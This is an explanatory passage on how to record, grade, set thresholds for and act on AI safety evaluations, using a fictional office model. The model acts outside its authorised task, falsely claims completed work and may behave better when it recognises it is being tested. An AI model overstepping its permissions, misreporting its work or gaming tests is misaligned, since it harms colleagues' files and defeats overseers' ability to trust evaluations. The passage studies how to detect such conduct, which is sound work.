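A single behaviour's rate can hide a problem in the same way. Suppose the evaluator ran each of 20 scenarios 20 times, and 11 of the 12 failures came from the scenario with the colleague's folder. The model failed 55% of those trials and only one of the other 380. With results recorded by scenario, the developer can see what to fix and a customer with shared folders can see what to avoid.

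*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem by giving every published score a path in a five-level hierarchy: a family of related tests, a composite of several tests, a single test, a part of that test, and the scoring rule. The paper traces the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" to the model's accuracy on the advanced questions in a test called MATH-500. In the fictional record, a path could lead from the ten behaviours to unauthorised actions, and then to the shared-folder scenario.

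### What else belongs in the record

Counts alone do not let an outsider interpret or repeat a test. The table continues the fictional example with the entries for unauthorised actions.

| Field | Example entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version of 1 March, highest reasoning setting | Readers may apply the score to a different model with the same name |
| Tools and safeguards | File editor and email on, output filter off | Readers may credit the model with restraint that came from a filter |
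| Access | Questions and answers, plus the model's written reasoning | Readers cannot tell which evidence the evaluator was unable to see |
| Prompts or their source | 20 scenarios by the evaluator, none shared with the developer | The developer may have supplied easy scenarios or trained on them |
| Number of trials | 20 scenarios, 20 counted runs of each | "No failures" could mean four clean runs |
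| Grader | An AI model from another company, with checks by two people | Readers cannot look for bias or repeat the grading |
| Threshold and its date | 1%, fixed on 20 February, before testing | The developer could pick a limit just above the result |
| Raw counts | 12 failures, with the severity of each | "3%" could mean 3 in 100 or 12 in 400 |
| Exclusions | 20 runs discarded and replaced because the human graders disagreed | The evaluator could discard awkward results unnoticed |
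| Deviations | Step limit raised from 50 to 80 after the first day | A change that affected the score looks like part of the plan |
| Signs that the model recognised the test | Written reasoning mentioned a possible test in 100 runs, none of them failures | Good behaviour for an examiner passes for ordinary good behaviour |

Minor changes in settings can change a score. NTI gives the example of running a model with its reasoning effort on "high" instead of "max", a choice evaluators do not always report. Safeguards can also differ depending on how the same model is accessed. Most evaluators test models through an API, the connection software developers use, while most consumers use an app. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to study how the two differ.

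The reason for excluding a run matters. Readers would lose little information about the model if the 20 runs had been discarded because of a power cut, but the evaluator discarded them because two people could not agree whether the model had overstepped. If it had overstepped in all 20, the true count would be 32 failures in 420 runs, or 7.6%, more than twice the reported rate. An evaluator could report both figures to show how much the result depends on the disputed runs.

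The score could also be lower because the model recognised the test. Excluding the 100 runs in which the model wrote that it might be in a test, the rate is 12 in 300, or 4%. The rate in ordinary use could still differ, because the excluded runs may have come from the least tempting scenarios, and the model may have recognised the test in other runs without writing it down. The International Network asks evaluators to report any test awareness that models express and to discuss how it might affect the result.

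A record can show that the evaluator set the threshold in advance only if someone else can confirm the date. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer that registers its threshold with an outside party before running a test, committing to treat a score below 60% as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level laboratory skills. Without that commitment, the developer could see a score of 63% and then decide that 65% was the right threshold.

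### When an AI model does the grading

The fictional evaluator has 4,000 trials to grade, which would take one person more than 530 hours at eight minutes each. An AI grader can work much faster and apply the same instructions each time, although its answers may vary between runs. Evaluators therefore use AI graders widely, and they have to show that the graders judge as a competent person would.

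The usual way to check an AI grader is to have people grade a representative sample without seeing the AI's marks, then compare the two sets. Simple agreement is a poor measure when failures are rare. If human graders find 12 failures in 400 trials, an AI grader that passes everything agrees with them 97% of the time but misses all 12 failures.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

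κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A grader that passes everything has a kappa of 0. If a better AI grader reports 14 failures, including nine of the 12 that people found, it disagrees with them on eight trials. Agreement is then 98%, but kappa is only about 0.68. The totals of 14 and 12 look close, even though the AI missed a quarter of the real failures and wrongly reported five others.

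The choice of sample matters for the same reason. If people regrade a random 40 of the 400 trials, they should expect about one failure and have more than a one-in-four chance of seeing none. A better plan is to regrade every trial the AI marked as a failure, to find any it marked wrongly, and a large random sample of those it passed, to find failures it missed.

The International Network also suggests using several AI graders or several rubrics, and using the human sample to correct the AI's total statistically. It asks evaluators to keep the grader's logs as well as the tested model's. If the grader has misapplied the rubric, the evaluator can regrade the old trials without running them again. The Network warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can easily score. An AI grader can reliably check whether a reply contains a helpline number, for instance, but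 a vulnerable user may need much more than that.

#### Models that favour their relatives

An AI grader can also be biased towards models from its own family. McCaslin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues, which found that AI graders recognised these models and scored them more favourably. The graders of late 2026 are very different, so the study does not show how large the bias is now. The bias probably also varies with the task, because a grader has more room for favouritism when it rates how caring a reply sounds than when it checks whether a file changed.

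Even a small bias could affect a comparison. If the grader in the fictional test came from the tested model's family and wrongly passed four of the 12 failures, the failure rate would fall from 3% to 2%. A competitor with the same true rate would still score 3% and look worse. A related grader might also miss failures without favouring the tested model. For example, similar training could lead both models to classify tidying up a colleague's folder as helpful, so the grader would not record it as a failure.

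Evaluators should therefore record the grading model's name, version and developer, and whether it is related to the tested model. They should also record the grader's instructions, since a change of wording can turn a failure into a pass. In its post *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the same international network, AAIMES Network, asks for the prompt and version of any AI judge. An evaluator that must use a related grader can also have an unrelated one mark the same trials, and publish both counts. Even if the two graders agree, they could both be making the same mistake, so people still need to check a sample.

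### What the standards ask for and what evaluators omit

McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM in August 2025 as a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. Their team included staff of METR and SecureBio, and 23 experts advised them. STREAM has 28 criteria, which cover the threat a test addresses, how the test was built and graded, the model's version and settings, the results, a comparison with human performance, and the conclusions. A reader awards one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion.

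STREAM's criteria are specific. For full credit on human grading, for example, a developer must say how many people graded each item and how they settled disagreements. The developer must also report how long its staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements about what the results meant. All this must appear in one document, because readers may miss details scattered over several. STREAM scores only the reporting, so a developer that described a bad test thoroughly could still earn a high mark.

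In June 2026, Reuel and colleagues measured how much evaluators report. They reviewed 52 papers to decide what a good report should contain, then collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, test and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The maximum length of the model's answer was missing in 95.6% of cases, and temperature, which controls how much the answers vary, was missing in 93.9%. For tests of agents, descriptions of the plan and limits of the run were always missing.

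Where outside evaluators and developers had both published results for the same model and test, the outside evaluators reported an average of 16.6% of the settings and the developers reported none. This comparison covers only 180 pairs, and 16.6% is still low. Documentation of the tests was also sparse. For the median test, it contained 10.7% of the information that Reuel and colleagues looked for.

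For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had published a result. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same measure, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than 5%. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the comparison does not account for random variation. Others may come from different settings, but readers cannot tell which when nobody reports the settings. The database also contains only what its sources supply, so some evaluators may have recorded details that it lacks.

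The International Network's guidance of July 2026 covers running a test more than writing it up. It recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring and measure its components separately, which supports a separate score for each behaviour. It also recommends keeping full logs with the model version, the company serving the model, the version of the test software and all the settings. Evaluators should adjust their prompts on one set of items and calculate the final score on another. Otherwise they might reword the prompts until the scored items gave the result they wanted.

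However, the guidance excludes propensity evaluations, which test how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and largely leaves tests of agents to other documents. STREAM also has a narrow scope, although McCaslin and colleagues expect much of it to apply to other fields. An evaluator counting unauthorised actions can follow both documents' advice on logs, graders and thresholds, but must decide alone how strong or realistic to make the temptation. That choice could affect the score more than any recorded setting.

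### What to publish and what to hold back

Full publication lets outsiders find mistakes that the evaluator missed, such as an ambiguous scenario, a rubric that penalises a sensible answer, or ten supposedly different trials that are nearly the same. The SIM-VAIL researchers published much of this material. The supplement to *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) includes the instructions for the simulated users, the qualities the AI judge assessed and the full instruction sheet for the clinicians who checked the method. Transluce plans to release its evaluation tools by the end of 2026.

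Publishing some test items would help criminals. A set of questions and correct answers about making a pathogen is close to a manual, and anyone can copy a successful jailbreak. McCaslin and colleagues let developers leave such details out if they give them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and the body adds a statement to the report. The developer can still publish a heavily redacted example and say how its difficulty compares with the rest. Readers have to rely on the independent body, but this gives them more assurance than the developer's word alone.

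Publishing harmless test items still risks contamination. The AAIMES Network warns that a developer can even use them to generate many similar items for training. It concludes that evaluators can reduce the risk substantially only by withholding a large proportion of the test. For the fictional test, the evaluator could publish the definition, the rubric, all the counts and two of the 20 scenarios, and an independent institute could inspect the other 18. This seems a better default than publishing everything, because if the test leaks, the next version of the model can't be given a trustworthy score on it.

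Developers need details of a failure to fix it, but if the evaluator sends the logs of all 12 unauthorised actions, the developer could train the model to leave colleagues' folders alone without making it more careful elsewhere. The evaluator should therefore write new scenarios of the same kind before the retest. It can still run the old ones, and if the model passes those but fails the new ones, the developer has fixed the examples and left the behaviour largely unchanged.

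## When a score counts as a failure

To decide whether a model with a 3% failure rate for unauthorised actions has passed, someone has to set a threshold, which is the highest acceptable rate, and a decision rule that turns an uncertain measurement into pass, fail or inconclusive. The evaluator has to fix both in advance. If it left the rule open, it could pass a doubtful result by tolerating more uncertainty.

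### Decision rules and guard bands

When a reading falls close to a limit, measurement uncertainty can make it unclear whether the item passes. Under ISO/IEC 17025, a decision rule describes how a laboratory will account for that uncertainty when it states whether the item meets a requirement. ILAC, the global association for laboratory accreditation, explains in *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) that a laboratory must agree the rule with its customer unless the specification already contains one, document the risk of a wrong verdict, and identify the rule in its report. ILAC expects this agreement before any measurement, because the same reading can pass under one rule and fail under another.

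The simplest rule compares the reading directly with the limit. Suppose a food store must stay at or below 4°C and the thermometer reads exactly 4.0°C. If errors are equally likely in both directions, there is about an even chance that the store is too warm. Similarly, *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) derives an approval probability of about 50% for a factory process exactly at the threshold. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) calls a decision that ignores uncertainty "worthless" in *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024).

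A guard band is a safety margin between the legal limit and the reading needed to pass. If the thermometer's 95% uncertainty is 0.3°C, the inspector passes the store only at 3.7°C or below. According to UKAS, a guard band as wide as the 95% uncertainty leaves at most a 2.5% risk of a false pass. A rule can also have a middle outcome. In one UKAS example, a pressure of up to 120 kPa passes, one above 130 kPa fails, and anything in between leads to a retest.

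Some AI researchers have adopted the idea. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) describes a system that sorts sensor readings into 95 categories, 53 of which were absent when the researchers measured again. Random guessing would choose an absent category 55.8% of the time. Before roll-out, the researchers required the system to choose one less than 27.9% of the time, half the rate of guessing, in at least 95% of repeat runs.

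### The ten behaviours against a 1% threshold

In the fictional record of the office model, the uncertainty comes mainly from the limited number of trials. A suitable confidence interval is the Wilson interval, which NIST's *Confidence intervals* sets out:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed failure rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If evaluators repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Evaluators can reasonably pass a behaviour if its whole interval is below 1%, fail it if the whole interval is above 1%, and otherwise call the result inconclusive.

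| Behaviour | Failures in 400 trials | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts outside the authorised task | 12 | 1.72% to 5.17% | Fail |
| Claims to have done work it did not do | 3 | 0.26% to 2.18% | Inconclusive |
| Each of the other eight | 0 | 0% to 0.95% | Pass |

The observed rate of false claims is 0.75%, which would pass if the evaluator compared it directly with the threshold. With the guard band, however, a model passes a 400-trial test only if it has no failures. One to seven failures are inconclusive, and eight or more are a fail. A larger test needs a smaller guard band, so a model could pass with up to 27 failures in 4,000 trials. If the rate of false claims stayed at exactly 0.75%, the model would need about 6,100 trials to pass.

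The more familiar formula, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), works badly here. For no failures it gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the model would never fail. For three failures it gives a range from about −0.1% to 1.6%, but a failure rate can't be negative. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small evaluations and found that with 100 questions, this method's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson intervals or a Bayesian alternative. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends Wilson for pass-or-fail data. NIST describes an exact calculation for cases with very few failures. Here it lowers the upper limit for a run with no failures to about 0.92%, which does not change the verdict.

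### When the trials mislead

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and a random sample of the work the model will do. The fictional evaluator used only 20 scenarios and ran each one 20 times. Repeated runs of a scenario tend to produce the same result, so they add less information than new scenarios would. In the extreme case where all 20 runs of each scenario always gave the same result, 400 trials without a failure would give only as much information as 20, and the upper limit would be 16% instead of 0.95%.

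The unauthorised actions show how much this can matter, because 11 of the 12 came from the scenario with a colleague's folder. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* adapts the formula by replacing n with an adjusted sample size. For these results, the variation between scenarios reduces the 400 trials to the equivalent of about 39 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 0.6% to 14%. The result is then inconclusive for the average rate over many kinds of task, but it is still a clear failure in the colleague's folder scenario, where the interval for 11 failures in 20 trials is about 34% to 74%. The evaluator therefore has to state in advance whether the threshold applies to the average or to each scenario. Even the adjusted interval is rough, since Bowyer and colleagues found that a common correction for grouped questions also performs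 poorly in small tests.

The mix of tasks in the trials may also differ from real use. The shared-folder scenario made up 5% of the test. If a developer declared that such tasks were only 1% of real use and reweighted the results, the estimated failure rate would fall from 3% to 0.8%. For a customer whose staff used shared folders for 40% of their tasks, the estimate would be about 22%. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes comparing the declared mix of tasks with actual use and penalizing the developer more for larger differences. In the paper's model, a larger penalty reduces exaggeration in the declared mix but cannot eliminate it. The numerical results come only from simulations that involved no real AI system.

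### Who bears the doubt

The three false claims do not settle whether the model meets the 1% threshold, but someone still has to decide whether to release it. BSI's *Statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements* explicitly gives no rule for acting on an inconclusive result. The developer may release the model under the principle "release unless failure is shown", but not under "release only if safety is shown". The table gives the chance of release when a single behaviour is tested in 400 independent trials and judged by the Wilson rule.

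| True failure rate | Release unless failure is shown | Release only if safety is shown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Almost 100% | 67% |
| 0.5% | 99.9% | 13% |
| 2% | 45% | 0.03% |

Under the permissive principle, a model with twice the acceptable failure rate would be released almost half the time, while under the strict one, a model with half the acceptable rate would usually be held back. In ILAC's terms, a pass-or-fail rule that lowers the consumer's risk of accepting a bad product raises the producer's risk of having a good one rejected. A larger test can reduce both risks, but it costs more.

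Other fields place the burden of proof according to which mistake they consider worse. Before issuing a speeding ticket, police may need to be 99.9% certain that the driver exceeded the limit. Anti-doping laboratories add a guard band to the limit to give athletes the benefit of the doubt, while food inspectors subtract one to protect consumers.

ILAC notes that those who receive a laboratory's verdict specify the rule and accept the risk of a mistake. This works well for a factory that orders tests of its own gauges. But a developer that commissions an AI evaluation may pass much of the risk to users and to people who never chose to use the model, which is a good reason not to let it choose the burden of proof alone. The strict principle is easiest to justify for irreversible harm. For a minor fault that users can spot and correct, withholding a useful model over an inconclusive result could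 do more harm than releasing it.

### Testing until the model passes

Suppose a model passes if it completes 100 trials without a failure. A model with a true failure rate of 2% has a 0.98¹⁰⁰ chance of passing, or about 13%. If the developer can run the test five times, the chance of at least one clean run is 1 − (1 − 0.133)⁵, or about 51%. The developer could then publish the clean run and truthfully report no failures in 100 trials, although five runs would contain ten failures on average.

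According to BioPharm International, some drug manufacturers tested a batch repeatedly until one sample met the specification, then accepted the whole batch on that result. The industry calls this "testing into compliance". The handling of failed tests became a major issue after the US government's 1993 lawsuit against Barr Laboratories.

The US Food and Drug Administration requires manufacturers to investigate every failed result, even if they have already rejected the batch. Its guidance, *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), says they should not attribute a failure to laboratory error unless the investigation clearly establishes one. An AI evaluator could apply the same principle by discarding a failed run if the logs show that the test network broke down, but not because the result looks odd. It should also check the passing runs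 for the same fault, since a broken network could have prevented the model from misbehaving.

Fresh test items guard against training on the old ones. NIST has launched a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, initially for models that process images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. A model can still pass fresh items by luck. If it has a 2% failure rate, it has a 13% chance of completing each new set of 100 equally difficult trials without a failure.

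If evaluators register each attempt before it begins, others can see when a result is missing. *PREP-Eval v1.0* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) recommends that evaluators submit their plans, including the criteria for success, to a time-stamped repository and later explain any departures from them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers preregistration best practice. In its version, the experiments and a draft report are reviewed and approved before the evaluator gets access to the model.

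*Reporting every run* lets readers combine the results. The Network recommends labelling the logs to separate final runs from debugging or development runs, so that a developer cannot later reclassify a bad final run. If the model has not changed, the evaluator should pool all the valid final runs. If the developer has changed the model, the earlier runs no longer describe it, but the number of attempts still affects the chance of a lucky pass.

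An evaluator can allow for this by making each new attempt harder to pass. deVadoss describes an error budget, a limit on the total chance of a false pass, which the evaluator divides among the attempts. With a total budget of 5%, the first attempt might use 2.5%, the second 1.25% and the third 0.625%. To show a failure rate below 1%, the model would then need to complete 368, 437 and 505 trials respectively without a failure. The total chance of a false pass stays below 5% however many attempts there are, but the tests eventually become impractically long, even for a good model. If the evaluator instead allowed the same chance of a false pass on every attempt, enough attempts would make a false pass almost certain.

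### Ten verdicts at once, and very rare failures

Testing many behaviours creates a similar problem within a single evaluation. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 1% on one behaviour has about a 5% chance of failing eight or more of 400 trials. If it had that rate on all ten behaviours and the results were independent, it would have about a 40% chance of failing at least one behaviour by bad luck. If its rates were just above 1%, it would have about a 17% chance of wrongly passing at least one.

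The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of error by the number of behaviours. For ten behaviours and a total of 5%, each verdict gets 0.5%. A clean run would then have to last 528 trials, compared with 299 for a single behaviour. The evaluator has to apply the correction to passes as well as failures, because if it applied only to failures, testing more behaviours would help a developer avoid a bad verdict. The failure for unauthorised actions still holds after the correction, because 12 or more failures would occur by chance in fewer than one test in 1,000 if the true rate were 1% and the trials independent.

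A 1% threshold is too high for rare catastrophic behaviour, but a lower threshold needs a much larger test. Suppose a model irreversibly deletes a company's backups in one task out of 10,000. A 400-trial test would miss this about 96% of the time. If customers gave the model a million such tasks a day, it would delete about 100 sets of backups daily.

After n clean, independent trials, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, an evaluator would need about 300,000 clean trials. Checking them by hand at eight minutes each would take 40,000 hours. A better rule for such conduct is to treat one confirmed case as a failure and a small clean sample as inconclusive. For other evidence, the evaluator can write scenarios that make the conduct more likely or test whether the model is capable of it. The developer can deny the model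 access to the backups so that the risk depends less on how the model behaves.

### Where the threshold comes from

A 1% threshold needs a better justification than being easy to remember. One way to justify a threshold is to work backwards from the harm it would allow. An office that gives the model 2,000 tasks a month would see about 20 unauthorised actions a month at a 1% rate. If the office could tolerate only two, the threshold should be 0.1%, and the model would need about 3,800 trials with no unauthorised actions to pass under the Wilson rule.

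Another approach is to compare the model with whatever would replace it. Suppose the model fails 3% of the time, an employee fails 1% of the time, and each failure costs £500. The employee's failures cost an average of £10 less per task, so the model is cheaper overall if employing the person costs over £10 more per task than using the model. deVadoss shows that a regulator that counts only failures will always favour withdrawing the less reliable system, whatever the alternative costs. His comparison is useful for ordinary office mistakes, but less so when the developer or customer saves the money and somebody else suffers the harm.

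The EU's AI Act requires "appropriate levels" of performance for some systems without giving a number. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) proposes max(floor, baseline − δ) as the minimum pass rate in a robustness test. The floor comes from a published benchmark or a standard, the baseline is the rate the provider claimed in its technical documents, and δ is the largest drop the provider declares tolerable. If the floor is 99%, the baseline 99.5% and δ one percentage point, the baseline minus δ is 98.5%, so the floor applies and the system must score at least 99%, equivalent to a 1% failure threshold.

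The formula still depends on judgement, but an auditor can see each judgement behind the number. A provider can lower the requirement to the floor by making a modest claim or declaring a large δ. A floor based on a benchmark may also reflect what current systems achieve, even if the public needs something better. As written, the check compares the measured pass rate directly with the requirement, so the evaluator would still have to add a guard band.

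No single party is well placed to set every threshold. The developer knows what the model can do but gains from a lenient threshold. The evaluator can explain how large a test each threshold needs but has no special authority to decide how much harm is acceptable. For harm to the public, a regulator that hears from the people at risk has the best claim to set the minimum standard. A customer could then set a stricter threshold for its own use, as a hospital might for a model that handles medical records.

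### When a pass understates the risk

If a model recognises that it is being tested, even a very large sample can give the wrong verdict. deVadoss models the measured failure rate as p(1 − dε), where p is the true rate, d is the share of trials the model recognises as tests, and ε is the fraction by which its failure rate falls in those trials. With a true rate of 3%, a model that recognised 80% of the trials and failed 90% less often in those would have a measured rate of 0.84%. More trials would narrow the confidence interval around 0.84%, making the evaluator more confident in a rate that is too low.

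He suggests checking a random sample of real tasks instead. The auditor chooses the sample secretly and publishes a cryptographic commitment, a kind of sealed record that prevents the auditor from changing the selection later. An independent party judges the outcomes after the model has finished. The model cannot behave better only in the audited tasks, because nothing distinguishes them from its other work. The method needs a model already in use, so before a public release it would suit a small pilot or internal use at the developer.

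A test of dangerous abilities can also miss a failure if it doesn't bring out the model's full ability. Suppose a model fails if it can correctly answer at least 60% of a set of hazardous biology questions. With a basic prompt, it correctly answers 52% of 400 questions, and the 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 57% lies wholly below the threshold. With better prompts and more time to reason, it might answer 68% correctly and clearly fail. The interval covers only chance variation in the answers, and no standard guard band allows for a poor prompt.

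The International Network suggests reserving 20% to 30% of the items for the final score, separate from those used to improve the prompts. An evaluator with 400 items would base the final score on only 80 to 120 of them, so a test may need many more items than the final score uses. The Network also warns that the company serving a model may use settings that weaken it, and advises evaluators to investigate large differences between their results and the developer's.

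NIST notes in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) that evaluation results are generally time-bound, and that recipients should understand that many are only probabilistic. For the biology test, the evaluator could report that the model scored below the threshold and state the prompts, reasoning setting and date of the test. A better prompting method would then be a reason to retest the model.

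## What management-system standards require after a failure

An evaluator has failed the fictional office model for acting outside its authorised task. Management-system standards describe how the developer should handle such a failure. ISO/IEC 42001, the one written for AI, dates from December 2023. ISO charges for the text, but the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces it without changes. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, also adopted it unmodified in March 2026, according to the European edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023). Developers in India and Europe can therefore expect auditors to apply the same requirements.

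### When a failed score breaches a requirement

ISO/IEC 42001 defines a nonconformity as the non-fulfilment of a requirement, and a requirement as a need or expectation that is "stated, generally implied or obligatory". A failed score is a nonconformity only if it breaches such a requirement. The requirement can come from a law, from a contract (a hospital might insist on fewer than one unauthorised action per 100 tasks), or from the company itself. ISO/IEC 42001 shares its core definitions with ISO 9001, the quality management standard, and a note in the final draft of the new edition of ISO 9001, ISO's *Quality management systems* (2026), confirms that an organisation can generate requirements itself.

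The office model's 12 failures in 400 trials are a bad result whoever set the 1% threshold. They are a nonconformity if the developer had adopted that threshold as a condition for release, but not if the evaluator chose it for its own report and the developer never accepted it.

The wording of the criterion determines whether an inconclusive result, such as the model's three false claims about its work, is a pass. The developer has not met the criterion if the test must show a rate below 1%, but has met it if the test only must not show a rate above 1%.

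If a developer sets no threshold, no score can breach it, and a lax threshold has almost the same effect. A competitor with a limit of 6% could get the same result and pass. An auditor who compared each company with its own criteria would find a nonconformity only at the stricter company.

Clause 6.1.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires criteria that help to distinguish acceptable from non-acceptable risks, so a company with no criteria breaches it whatever its model scores. However, the criteria may be words such as "low" and "high". The guidance suggests basing acceptable values on experts' advice and on how well people do the work without AI, but leaves the company to choose the numbers.

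A requirement can also be "generally implied" by custom or common practice. Anyone who asks an assistant to correct one file expects it to leave colleagues' files alone, and an auditor could treat this as an implied requirement. It would be much harder to argue that custom allows a failure rate of 1% but not 3%, because AI models have not done office work long enough for such a custom to form.

### Clause 10.2 and the 12 failures

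If the developer did adopt the 1% limit, Clause 10.2 on nonconformity and corrective action applies. The clause is less than a page long and sets no deadline.

The developer must first control and correct the problem, where applicable, and deal with the consequences. Before a public release, it could withhold this version from new users and remove the model's permission to write outside the folder the user has named. If employees already use the model, the developer should also search the logs for changes to other people's files, restore the originals and tell their owners. Undoing the 12 changes made during the test would achieve nothing, since those files existed only for the test.

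Next, the developer evaluates whether it needs to remove the cause. It has to review the nonconformity, determine its causes, and find out whether similar ones exist or could occur. Eleven of the 12 failures came from the shared-folder scenario. Training may have rewarded finishing tasks without penalising edits in the wrong place. The model's standing instructions may not have been clear about what counts as authorised, or the file tool may have opened every folder by default.

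The developer can test these explanations by changing one thing at a time. The model failed 55% of its runs in this scenario, so 40 more runs should produce about 22 failures. If 40 runs with clearer instructions produce none, the old instructions were very probably part of the cause. If a version from before the last round of training rarely oversteps, the developer should look closely at that training.

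The clause requires the organisation to prevent the nonconformity from recurring or occurring "elsewhere". The model could behave similarly with a shared calendar, a team mailbox or a customer database. Another model with the same training could have the same fault, even if nobody has tested for it. The cause may also lie in how the company works. If the training team noticed the behaviour in January but had no duty to report it, retraining the model would leave the company just as likely to miss the next fault.

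The developer must then implement any action needed. It could conclude that none is, because the clause only requires it to evaluate the need for action. Corrective actions must be "appropriate to the effects" of the nonconformity. Retraining a model because it corrected spelling in a colleague's notes might be excessive, but the deletion of customer records would justify extensive work. If a company has not recorded the severity of each failure, it can easily classify them all as minor.

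Afterwards, the developer reviews whether the action worked and changes its management system if necessary. For example, it might require new tests whenever a model gains access to another shared tool. The developer must keep evidence of the nature of the nonconformity, the actions it took and their results. The list of required evidence does not expressly include the cause, or the name of anyone who decided that no action was needed, so a record with little detail could comply. The developer does not have to publish this evidence.

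#### Patching the tested prompts

Quality managers distinguish a correction, which fixes a particular failure, from a corrective action, which removes its cause. The two are easy to confuse in AI because a developer may retrain the model for either purpose.

Suppose the developer trains the model on the evaluator's 20 scenarios, repeats the old test and gets no failures in 400 trials. The evaluator then writes 20 new scenarios involving calendars, mailboxes and databases, and the model oversteps nine times in 400 trials, which is still a failing score. The fall from 12 failures to nine is not good evidence of any improvement, because chance could easily account for it and the scenarios were different.

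If the developer had removed the cause, the model should also have done well in the new scenarios. Changing the reward in training might achieve this. A more certain remedy is to restrict the file tool so that the model can write only to files the user has selected. The model might still try to change others, and would still fail under a rubric that counted blocked attempts, but the colleague's files would be safe as long as the customer kept the restriction on. The developer's record should make clear that the restriction reduced the harm without changing the model's tendency to overstep.

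Clause 10.2 does not specify how to review whether a corrective action has worked. It does not mention new scenarios, a minimum number of trials or an outside evaluator. A developer could present the clean retest on the old scenarios as its review, and a knowledgeable auditor would have to challenge it.

### Whether ISO/IEC 42001 forbids release

The main clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 apply to every organisation that claims to follow it. Annex A lists 38 controls, which are specific measures for managing risk. An organisation has to compare its own controls with this list, but may leave some out if it justifies the omission in a document called a statement of applicability. Annex B gives guidance on each control, using "should" where a requirement would use "shall", and organisations need not justify departing from it.

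Several of these provisions affect what happens between a failed score and a release.

| Provision | What the company must do | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1.3, risk treatment | Obtain designated managers' approval of its plan and of the remaining risk | Lets those managers accept the risk |
| 8.1, operational control | Monitor its controls and consider corrective action if they do not achieve the intended results | Does not forbid release |
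| A.6.2.4, verification and validation | Define and document its checks and the criteria for using them | Does not forbid release by itself |
| A.6.2.5, deployment | Write a deployment plan and ensure that "appropriate requirements" are met first | Rules out release if the company made a passing score one of those requirements |
| A.6.2.6, operation and monitoring | Arrange monitoring, repairs, updates and support | Applies mainly after release |
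| 9.1, measurement | Decide what to measure, how and when, and evaluate the results | Does not forbid release |
| 9.3, management review | Have top management review trends in nonconformities, measurements and audits at planned intervals | May take place months after release |

The control on deployment, A.6.2.5, comes closest to a prohibition. According to the guidance in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, the requirements for deployment can include checks to pass, performance targets, user testing and management sign-offs. If the developer's plan makes a rate below 1% a condition of deployment, releasing the model after this test breaches the control.

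The developer decides which requirements are appropriate. It could leave the outside evaluator's score out of the plan, or omit the whole control if it could justify the omission. It could also change the criterion. When a system cannot meet its documented criteria, the guidance for A.6.2.4 advises the organisation to reconsider or manage the deficiencies of the system's intended use and performance requirements, and to address the effects on people.

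That advice can lead to a sensible decision, such as selling the model only to offices without shared folders and enforcing this with technical limits. The developer could also raise its threshold from 1% to 6% after seeing the result. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't expressly forbid this, but it requires the developer to control changes to its documents, for example by tracking versions. An auditor should then be able to see that the developer raised the threshold from 1% after the test.

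The guidance also allows a company to specify acceptable reasons for missing a performance target, such as poor image resolution for a system that recognises objects. A developer could similarly list confusing folder permissions as an acceptable reason for the office model to miss its target, but this would not help a customer whose folders had such permissions.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, a failed evaluation does not by itself forbid a model's release, but the release can breach the company's own plan, and designated managers must accept the remaining risk. The standard does not require those managers to be independent of the team that wants to launch.

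If the company goes ahead with the release, it has to monitor the model's performance. The guidance suggests a plan for failures, which could include returning to an earlier version, turning off a feature and notifying customers. Another control requires a channel for reporting concerns, and its guidance recommends confidentiality or anonymity and protection from reprisals. An engineer who noticed that a failed score had disappeared from the deployment plan could use this channel before the release.

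### Release and concession under ISO 9001

ISO 9001 has a stronger rule about release. Brunato reported ISO's publication date for a new edition in *ISO 9001:2026 to be Published on September 16, 2026*. The American National Standards Institute's *ISO 9001:2026* describes the new edition as replacing the 2015 one while keeping its core framework. In *ISO 9001 publication date confirmed*, LRQA expects companies to have until about September 2029 to change over, with certificates under the 2015 edition remaining valid until then.

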